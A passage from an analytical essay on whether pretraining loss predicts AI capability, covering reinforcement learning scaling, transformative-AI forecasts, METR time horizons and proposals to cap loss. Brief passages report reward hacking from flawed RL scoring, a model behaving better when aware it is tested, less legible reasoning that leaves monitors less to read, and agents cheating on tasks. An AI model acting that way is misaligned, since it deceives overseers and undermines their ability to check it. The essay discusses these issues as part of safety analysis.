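| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so Claude's lower numbers don't mean it predicts better. Comparisons within each company are fair. From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed while the score rose by 22 points. As a rough guide to the size of that change, a rise from 127 to 149 on Epoch AI's public scale would take a model from about 2% to about 68% on ARC-AGI.

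The GPT-4.5 row is the most informative. Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 answers without first reasoning at length, but its loss was 0.028 lower and it scored 10 points higher. That fits the task assumption, though OpenAI may also have improved its post-training in the months between them. But o1's gain over GPT-4o was one and a half times as large, with no fall in loss. Better pretraining helped, but developers could gain more by other means.

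Later models widened the gap in capability. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 had a similar loss to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 on the public index, well above GPT-5.

Loss and capability did improve together in Anthropic's 2026 models. 机器之心 reports that loss fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 in June to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, while the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. The score therefore rose between 6 and 7 points for every 0.01 drop in loss, compared with about 10 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5. Among the three Sonnets, the score rose without any fall in loss. Even within 2026, a lower loss didn't always come with a higher score. An unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, 0.238 against 0.243, but scored 1.6 points less.

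Loss can also start falling faster without capability improving faster. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster in early 2026, but that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. Pretraining may have supplied some of the progress that had been coming from post-training, so capability kept improving at roughly its old pace even as loss fell faster.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability, but no upper bound. A developer with a good base model can count on a fairly capable system after ordinary post-training, and may get a much better one. Capability forecasts based on loss alone are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

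### What developers add after pretraining

The losses of GPT-4o and o1 agree to three decimal places, as expected if OpenAI built both on the same base model or on nearly identical ones.

Reinforcement learning can raise a base model's score because the base model imitates all the kinds of text it has seen, including careless text. Suppose it answers math questions off the cuff 90% of the time, with a 20% success rate, and works through them 10% of the time, with an 80% success rate. Its overall success rate is 26%. If reinforcement learning rewards correct answers until the model always works through the question, its success rate rises to 80%, although it has learned no new mathematics. Its earlier mix of approaches predicted text well because people often answer off the cuff.

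Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning does beyond this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared open models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts, which suggests that the training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. If that holds generally, the base model limits what post-training can achieve, and loss matters more than Kaplan's table suggests. But these experiments used much less reinforcement learning than today's leading models receive, and longer training might well produce solutions that the base model would practically never find.

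Written reasoning helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to give the product of two four-digit numbers immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within that limit. If it writes out the partial products first, it can spread the work over many tokens and use each result in the next step. Loss doesn't measure this benefit, because the model has to predict the next token of somebody else's text without writing out any reasoning first.

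Two customers can get quite different capabilities from identical weights, depending on the tools and computation they give the model. A model that can run a program doesn't need to multiply reliably, and one that can search the web doesn't need to remember every date. A customer can also pay for more computation, such as repeated attempts at the same problem, which help if a test can identify the right answer.

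The timing of progress supports this explanation. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. But the additions all came within a short period, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Others credit AI coding agents with Anthropic's speed-up, but nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same speed-up from large-scale reasoning training, arriving later. Two companies speeding up at different times is better evidence for this explanation than a single industry-wide speed-up would be. But Anthropic's pretraining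 loss also fell substantially between early 2025 and April 2026, so better base models could account for part of its speed-up.

### How reinforcement learning scales

If reinforcement learning had scaling laws as reliable as those for pretraining, a forecaster could combine the two. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). They fitted this curve:

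R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the model's average success rate on problems kept out of the training set, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented constants (a start of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, M = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1), it gives:

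| Compute for reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% |

Most of the gain in this example comes within two orders of magnitude of compute, and the last tenfold increase adds very little. By contrast, the reducible part of pretraining loss shrinks by a modest and fairly steady proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, over a far wider range. A developer who has reached the flat part of the reinforcement-learning curve must raise the curve's ceiling to improve performance much further.

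Khatri and colleagues found that some choices raise the ceiling and others only change how fast the model approaches it. Using a larger model raised the ceiling, and calculating the final token probabilities with greater numerical precision raised it from about 52% to 61%. A method that looks best in a short run may have a lower ceiling than the alternatives, so a developer who chooses too early can pick the wrong one.

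*To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the best method depends on scale. It compares two popular algorithms across more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same problem. PPO generally performed better when each update used few attempts, and the critic was worth training when compute was scarce. With large compute budgets, GRPO could match PPO using less training compute. Developers can use these results to choose a method, but not to forecast how capable a model will become.

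A forecast also has to account for the base model. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. The larger models learned more from the same compute and data, though the advantage of size showed signs of levelling off. Better pretraining can therefore improve a model directly and also make later training more effective.

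Toby Ord argues in his essay on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning that a model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens or more before it receives a signal of success or failure. That signal carries at most one bit of information. He estimates that training on such tasks provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour than pretraining. A bit about whether a proof worked may be much more useful than a bit about which word comes next in a text, which is probably why o1 and o3 could still gain so much. But the low rate of information is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can keep producing gains of that size.

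Predictions of reinforcement learning results also extrapolate much less far than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems, which spanned a thousandfold increase in compute. For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to roughly the first half and predicted the rest. They predicted success on problems like those in training, so forecasting hacking or persuasion ability would require separate curves.

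### Differences that arise during pretraining

Models with equal loss can differ in capability even before post-training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated simplified artificial text, on which models could reach the lowest possible loss, and then tested how well these models transferred to other tasks. Among models with the same loss, larger ones transferred better, as did those trained further after their loss had stopped falling. The choice of training algorithm also affected transfer.

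One proposed explanation is that models with equal loss differ in how flat the loss is around their final weights. In a flat region, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, while in a sharp one they make it much worse. Flatter models transferred better to other tasks, and the random noise in ordinary training tends to move models toward flat regions even when the loss can fall no further. An extreme example shows why equal loss allows such differences. An enormous table listing the right probabilities for every passage would have the lowest possible loss but contain nothing that another task could use.

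By contrast, Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss got about the same benchmark scores. But they trained all their models on the same text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Their models were also still far from the lowest possible loss, so any two with equal loss had probably learned much the same things. The two results are consistent if loss is a good guide to capability among similar models that still have much to learn, and a worse one when models differ in design or approach the lowest possible loss.

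A model with a lower loss can even be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favor the more accurate model. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. The other is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. The first has a loss of 0.69 and the second 0.50, because the first model's few confident mistakes raise its loss by more than its extra correct answers lower it.

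### Progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise without a fall in loss, but he may have picked the most striking ones. Ivanov estimated how much this happens across 19 open-weight reasoning models. He fitted an equation of this form:

ECI = a + b · (base model's log-perplexity) + c · (release date)

The constant c measures how much higher a newer model scores than an older one with the same loss. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

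He then estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). With loss held constant, the rate of improvement was 52% of that total (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code.

A high R² is easy to get here, because almost any measure of pretraining would separate the smallest of these models from the largest. Ivanov left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on his machine. Some checks, such as using only one company's models, changed the estimate more than others, though it stayed within the error margins.

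A harder problem is that the 6.9 points gained at "fixed loss" include every improvement that came with time and didn't show up in loss: better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, training text that suits the benchmarks, and training for the tests themselves. If developers of open-weight models have been training more for the tests, as Epoch AI suspects some do, part of the gain isn't general capability.

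The estimate may be too low for other models. All 19 models in the study already reason before answering, so it leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out eleven months earlier. Open-weight reasoning models at a fixed loss would take more than three years to gain that much, ignoring the difference between the two scales. Ivanov acknowledges that his result may not transfer to the leading closed models.

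He still concludes from it that if governments or companies capped loss, progress would slow to about half its speed at most. Developers would put the effort they now spend on pretraining into post-training, which could push progress above that. But they might run out of ways to improve a base model they weren't allowed to replace, and then the cap would slow them more than he estimates. A trend from years when both kinds of training were improving can't show which would happen.

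### Loss as a limit on development

This matters because Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose such limits. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone.

Pachocki favors loss as a measure partly because this single number covers a very broad range of abilities. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Pachocki also thinks loss has remained a reliable gauge while benchmarks stopped being informative within months of release. A test becomes useless once models answer nearly everything correctly, but a model can keep improving at predicting text until it reaches the irreducible loss.

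机器之心 adds two safety reasons for measuring loss. First, a new low in loss can be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. It is only a general warning, since no one knows which abilities appear at which loss. Second, a developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage that may introduce the dangerous behavior. Ability tests on the finished model come after that stage, so they can't easily replace this early measurement.

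Loss is also a better measure of capability than training compute, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define frontier models. Both laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and most Claude models of 2026 fall below it. Kaplan agrees that loss reflects capability much better than compute does and values it as a research tool, but he has three objections to using it as a limit.

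The first follows from his table. A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Pachocki can reply that his limits would include other measurements. But whenever the danger came from post-training, the limits would have to rely on those other measurements to detect it.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their losses look worse, and a cap would give them a reason to. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss. A developer that changed this schedule could report a higher loss and still get the same results after reinforcement learning. It could also add other goals to the training, or use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once and has no ordinary next-token loss. None of this requires bad faith, and customers wouldn't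 notice, because they don't pay for loss. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity no matter how capable it was.

A company that wanted a lower ECI would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. Auditors could also undo some of the tricks with loss, for example by finishing the learning-rate schedule themselves before measuring. To do that, they would need access to the base model and its training software, and they would need to know which tricks to look for.

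The third objection is that a cap could make AI more dangerous, because companies that couldn't improve their base models would train smaller ones harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to pursue a higher score in ways nobody wanted. More intense training makes this worse. As evidence that stronger base models behave better, Kaplan gives misalignment scores (lower is better) from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. From the weakest base model to the strongest, 机器之心 lists the scores as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

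Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. As far as we can tell from the scores, the four models differ in the strength of their base models but not in how hard Anthropic trained them afterward, so comparing them doesn't test whether a small model with much more reinforcement learning would be worse.

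Better pretraining carries its own danger because a model with a lower loss can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves human and automated monitors less to read. OpenAI has found that its models can do a wider range of tasks this way as loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with the models they monitor, and he considers a cap on pretraining alone the greater risk. His reply depends on the monitors keeping up, and Pachocki's proposal would have companies show that they do before going further.

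Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a capability index such as the ECI, taken after post-training; tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. These measures would cover more of what makes a model dangerous than loss does, but several of the results would come only once the model existed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a partial remedy in which a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research.

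## Two models that turn loss or compute into a forecast of transformative AI

A company that wants to stop before loss reaches a dangerous level has to know what that level is. The reach assumption depends on the same information, plus a date. Two well-known models are meant to estimate both. The Direct Approach, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, starts from loss. Ajeya Cotra's older biological anchors model starts from the computing power of the human brain.

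Both models forecast transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines as AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. AI could have that effect while people stayed in charge, so even a perfect forecast of transformative AI would not show whether the sufficiency assumption is true.

### Telling a model from a person

The Direct Approach uses a simplified Turing test in which a judge reads a text one token at a time and decides whether a person or a language model wrote it. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use the model's loss to derive how many tokens the judge needs.

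Suppose people write only two words, "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%, and the model gives each word 50%. People write "dog" 1.2 times as often as the model does and "cat" 0.8 times as often, so the judge multiplies the odds that the author is human by 1.2 after each "dog" and by 0.8 after each "cat". On a logarithmic scale, this means adding 0.182 or subtracting 0.223. If a person is writing, the log odds rise by an average of 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020 nats per word.

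The model's loss on the person's text is ln 2, or 0.693. A predictor that knew the 60–40 split would still have a loss of 0.673, the irreducible loss in this example. The difference is again 0.020. The two numbers are always equal because the evidence from each token is the logarithm of the human probability minus the logarithm of the model's probability, and the average of that evidence over human text is the model's loss minus the irreducible loss.

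If the model is writing, the evidence favors the model, also by an average of about 0.020 nats per word in this example. The two averages are this close only when the model's writing already resembles a person's.

A judge who starts with even odds and wants odds of 9 to 1 needs about ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of evidence:

tokens needed ≈ ln 9/(L − E)

| Excess loss (L − E) | Tokens an ideal judge needs |
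|---|---|
| 0.25 (about Chinchilla's) | 9 |
| 0.02 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 220 |
| 0.001 | 2,200 |

These are rough averages. Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller formula gives numbers about 20% lower because it accounts for cases where the judge stops at the wrong answer. It also assumes that the statistical properties of language stay the same throughout a text. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation, since a word can depend on something much earlier in the text.

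They call the number of tokens the model's k-performance. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program's k-performance is 250. Few games last that long, so the program must play at least about as well as a grandmaster.

### From papers to research

Human judges don't know the exact probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a "slowdown factor". A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, as if they noticed only a fiftieth of the evidence.

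Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, so Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses an internal poll with a median of 53 and a 15th-to-85th percentile range of about 10 to 290. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, estimated it from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 60–70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens. An ideal judge would have learned much more from that many tokens, and comparing the two gives a slowdown of 5 to 14. The estimate depends on a guess at GPT-4's training compute, and the game also used other models. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubts that a constant slowdown is the right idea, because people who knew their own slowdown could correct for it. It may be more realistic to assume that people sometimes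 read evidence as pointing the wrong way.

The forecast also needs a length of text. Epoch AI bases this on scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, because it thinks that AI able to produce real scientific work would probably be transformative. The 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues then gives the compute at which a judge would need a whole paper to reach odds of 9 to 1:

| Slowdown factor | Excess loss the model may have | Training compute (operations) |
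|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | about 10^35 |
| 50 | 0.02 | about 10^31 |
| 250 | 0.1 | about 10^26 |

The first and last rows differ only in how perceptive the judge is, but the first needs about a billion times as much compute. This is because doubling the length over which a model passes requires halving its excess loss, which takes roughly a hundred times as much compute. Liu, using a slowdown of 10, calculates that a scaled-up GPT that could pass for the author of a 4,000-word paper would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence won't be just a bigger GPT.

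*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* treats research as a single step, writing good papers. Barnett acknowledges that research also involves forming hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data, but he argues that a good, non-fraudulent paper must come from a process that did the rest properly. His central claim is that a model is competent at a task if a judge can't tell its work from a person's. If the model were worse than people, the judge could use its mistakes to identify it.

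A model can do a task well without doing it the way a person would, as a program can play Go brilliantly but nothing like a human. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore describe their result as an upper bound on the compute needed. Imitating scientists so well that nobody can tell the difference would be one way to automate science, but developers may find another that takes less compute.

### Where the step can fail

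The calculation requires a very precise value for the irreducible loss. In the middle row of the table, the model's excess loss can be at most 0.02. The two fits to the Chinchilla experiments give irreducible losses of 1.69 and 1.82, a difference more than six times as large. With the constants from the later fit, which Besiroglu helped to make, the compute requirement in the middle row falls from 10^31 operations to about 10^29.

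Either figure may differ from the true unpredictability of human writing, because E is the loss that one kind of network approaches on one collection of text. If the true value is 0.02 nats below E, a network of this kind will have at least that much excess loss however large it gets. Liu compares E with older estimates of the entropy of English, from guessing games and file compression. Most are around 0.8 bits per character, while 1.69 nats per token converts to about 0.54. But the older figures are mostly upper limits, and 0.8 can't be the floor for the text Chinchilla was tested on, because its actual loss there converts to only about 0.62.

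Another problem is that loss measures how well a model continues text by people, while the judge reads text in which the model continues its own writing. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly except that each token has a 1% chance of being something no person would write. Its excess loss on human text is 0.01, so by the formula a judge needs 220 tokens. But the judge can identify the model from the first such token, which appears after 100 tokens on average. The problem gets worse if one mistake leads the model to make others. Sempere makes a related objection to the assumption that the judge stops close to the chosen odds. This assumption can fail when most of a model's output is nearly indistinguishable from a person's, because the judge may learn almost nothing for pages and then suddenly become certain.

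Such mistakes can't matter much if the total excess loss over the whole text is tiny. At 0.02 nats in total, no judge can be right more than about 55% of the time, even if the model wrote every word. But with a slowdown of 50, the Direct Approach lets a model pass with a total excess of about 110 nats over the paper, which would leave an ideal judge in no doubt that a model wrote it. The human judge has missed 98% of the evidence, and some of it could be what makes the paper wrong. Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge use tools and take unlimited time, which would catch more errors. But a better judge has a lower slowdown factor, and the table shows how much that raises the compute required.

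Some of the work behind a text also can't be learned from it. A perfect imitation of a weather diary would mention rain as often as it really rains, but nobody could use it to find out whether it rained last Tuesday. A model could likewise write a flawless chemistry paper with plausible measurements and no experiment behind them. If nobody could have predicted the true measurement from the preceding text, that uncertainty is part of the irreducible loss, so not knowing the measurement doesn't hurt the model's score. Barnett's inference from writing papers to doing research works much better for a mathematical proof, where everything needed to check the result is on the page.

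Imitating research papers can also be harder than doing research. A paper leaves out drafts and failed attempts, so a model that writes a correct proof straight through has done something few mathematicians could. This is another reason to read the result as an upper bound.

The mix of training text is also a problem. A commenter on Barnett's post points out that AI companies have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they could get. Training on more text of other kinds could keep lowering the average loss without making a model any better at science.

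Finally, a perfect imitator of scientists is only as good as scientists, but Dung's powerful AI has to be better than people in some domains. A million tireless copies of an ordinary researcher might well outdo every research institute in the world, but that conclusion rests on Dung's points about speed and copying, not on the loss. Beyond the human level, loss on human text may become misleading, because a model that writes better papers than people do is easier to tell apart from human writers.

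### Epoch AI's dates

Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, chip prices and better methods. The published version of the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029.

By then, Epoch AI had revised the model several times. The method gives an upper bound, so in July 2023 Epoch AI began to correct for this by moving every estimate two-sevenths of the way toward 10^25 operations on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 10^32 becomes 10^30. The size of this correction is a judgment call. In October, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about spending growth and progress in methods, and in January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive this century.

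These dates were not simply the researchers' own beliefs. Barnett thought it most likely that the approach would prove useless for forecasting, though he hoped it would be better than the alternatives. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043, and in the comments on it Barnett puts his own central estimate at about 10^32 operations with 2023 methods, give or take three orders of magnitude. By April 2025, Besiroglu expected transformative AI in 2045 or later, according to the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

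Changing the inputs doesn't settle the disagreement. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reran the model with estimates of spending and algorithmic progress from participants in a forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the same forecasters had put the chance of that below 20%. They evidently rejected something in the model's structure, such as the assumption that an AI able to imitate text could transform the economy.

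Developments up to 2026 support the claim that the method gives an upper bound. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor for OpenAI's test code is 0.5. The model that Pachocki associates with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, so an ideal judge could identify it within about nine tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 within about 420, both far less than the length of a paper. If the floor is near 0.5, models started to do valuable research long before they could pass for researchers, with the help of reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, which the Direct Approach leaves out. The bound may therefore be correct but of little use for predicting when a particular ability will arrive.

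### Cotra's effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, doesn't use loss to decide when a model is good enough. She assumes that a transformative model would need roughly as much computation per second as a human brain, and asks how much it would cost to train a network of that size. Her main formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^a

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of processing that corresponds to one second of a person's activity. P is the number of parameters. K × P^a is the number of rounds of experience the model needs, which grows with the model's size. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each round lasts, or roughly how long the model has to act before it is possible to tell in training whether a small change made it better or worse.

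A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, but a model learning to run a company might have to compute for a year before it gets feedback on whether a decision was good. H multiplies the total to account for this extra computation.

Cotra works through the case of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes that it has 3 billion parameters, somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, and performs 10^11 operations per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and a = 0.8, it needs about 65 billion rounds. Since a person takes hours to learn such a game, she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Multiplying these together gives about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. Changing only the horizon gives:

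| Effective horizon length | Training compute (operations) | Cost at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10^21 | $65,000 |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10^25 | $200 million |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^29 | $2 trillion |

For a transformative model, Cotra's central figures are 10^16 operations per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She considers three ranges of horizon length, with wide uncertainty about every number:

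| Case | Median horizon | Median training compute (operations) | Does cheap next-token training carry over to long tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 | Almost entirely, with very little further training |
| Medium | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | Partly, but some skills need feedback over hours or days |
| Long | 1 year | 10^38 | Not enough for key skills, which need feedback over months or years |

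The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably produced that ability by selecting animals on how they did over their whole lifetimes, so training a model to have it might also need rounds that last months or years.

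Even a small amount of such training would account for most of the compute. If 1% of the rounds last a year and the rest are instantaneous, the average round lasts more than three and a half days, which is about ten thousand times the median horizon in the short case.

Cotra also gives reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a decision that looks wise without waiting for its consequences, much as parents reward children for doing their homework. A skill may also carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. OpenAI's Dota bot had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat strong human players in games that last about twenty minutes because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

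Cotra also suggested that developers could train a model to take short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to imitate the result. Reasoning models later used something similar to the first two parts of this process, which makes the short case more plausible than it seemed when GPT-3 was new. She was very uncertain, and thought much of the disagreement over dates came from different intuitions about horizon length.

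### Dung's ten orders of magnitude

Cotra's model has one part that estimates how much compute transformative AI needs and another that estimates how much developers will be able to afford. Dung uses only the second part, the source of his ten-billionfold increase in compute by 2100. That part assumes that computing gets cheaper and that a growing economy spends more on AI.

The projection starts from a training run of about 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and grows by ten orders of magnitude, to about 4 × 10^36, by 2100. More than six of those orders of magnitude come from cheaper computing. The 2100 figure is well above Cotra's medians for the short and medium cases, but about 25 times smaller than her median for the long one. Better methods could close that gap. According to the blog Cold Takes, Cotra's report implies that even the highest requirements will probably become affordable this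 century, if models keep getting larger and more efficient at the rates she estimates.

Dung can conclude from this projection that if scaling up current methods is enough for AGI, there will be time and money to do it before 2100. The projection is not evidence that scaling is enough, and a reader could accept every number in it while expecting the gains from scaling to stop short of human ability. Dung relies on the record of improving benchmarks to argue that scaling is enough.

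He also doesn't say where the training material would come from. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling rule, ten orders of magnitude more compute would require about 100,000 times as much text, far more than people have written. Developers would have to get most of their training material from other sources, such as simulated environments or text generated by other models. Feedback in such environments often comes only at the end of a long task, which in Cotra's model means a long horizon length and therefore a lot of training compute.

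### Bio anchors in hindsight

Cotra's forecast put transformative AI around the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that most of the model held up well and that its error came mostly from one number, the rate at which better methods make training more efficient. Cotra predicted spending growth and falling computing prices nearly correctly, but she expected efficiency to improve by about 30% each year, and Epoch AI's later data put the figure at about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, and had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

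Taking compute and methods together, her assumptions amounted to 3.6 times more effective compute each year, and the real figure was about 10.7. Over six years, that makes a difference of nearly 700-fold. Starting from about 10^23 operations for GPT-3 in 2020 and holding each rate constant gives these dates for Cotra's three medians:

| Case | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
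| Short (10^31) | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium (3 × 10^34) | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long (10^38) | 2047 | 2035 |

These aren't Cotra's own dates, and the later ones are too early, because spending can't keep growing at such rates once training runs take up a noticeable share of the economy. But the table shows how much the rate matters. At the faster rate, the long case arrives about when the short case does at the slower rate, even though it needs ten million times as much compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the forecaster John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, the estimated date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

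Correcting the rate doesn't confirm Cotra's estimates of how much compute a transformative model needs. Those estimates span more than twenty orders of magnitude, and no such model exists to check them against. A forecast can also reach a plausible date because its errors cancel out, a possibility Astral Codex Ten leaves open. It is also uncertain how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models, as Kaplan says they have for Claude, better methods must account for even more of the progress.

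Astral Codex Ten also argues that the "seconds" version of the model is ruled out, because AI can already do many tasks that take people hours and yet isn't AGI. This confuses how long a task takes a person with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model must act in training before it gets useful feedback. A model trained almost entirely on next-token prediction could still complete a day's work, as would be expected in the short case if skills carry over. Success on longer tasks could therefore be evidence for the short case, or it could come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which has longer horizons. Telling these apart requires knowing how much of each kind of training went into the models, and the companies mostly keep that secret.

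## Measuring long tasks, hacking, persuasion and research directly

The Direct Approach estimates future AI ability from the loss, and the biological anchors model estimates it from the brain's computing power. Researchers can also test the reach assumption directly, by giving AI systems the kind of work that the disempowerment argument is about and comparing their results with people's. By late 2026 they had done this for long software tasks, codebreaking, persuasion and AI research. The AI systems beat experts in several of these tests and did worse than ordinary employees in others.

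### How METR times tasks

METR's time horizon is the best known of these measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it because ordinary benchmarks each cover a narrow range of difficulty. Models soon solve nearly everything on a benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one, but scores on the two are not on a common scale.

The common scale is how long a task takes a person with the relevant skills. David Rein, a co-author, gives examples in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The easiest tasks take seconds, such as picking from a few file names the file most likely to contain a password. GPT-2 could already do that in 2019. A middling task, writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file, takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest is repairing a neural network's scrambled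 embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens). Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do that decently.

METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the rest of the procedure. An AI agent with suitable tools attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed by cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

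P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that chance is 50%. The constant b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The agent's chance of success is about even across such tasks, but it varies widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task also has to be a single connected piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour math problems counts as doing a one-hour task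 a thousand times.

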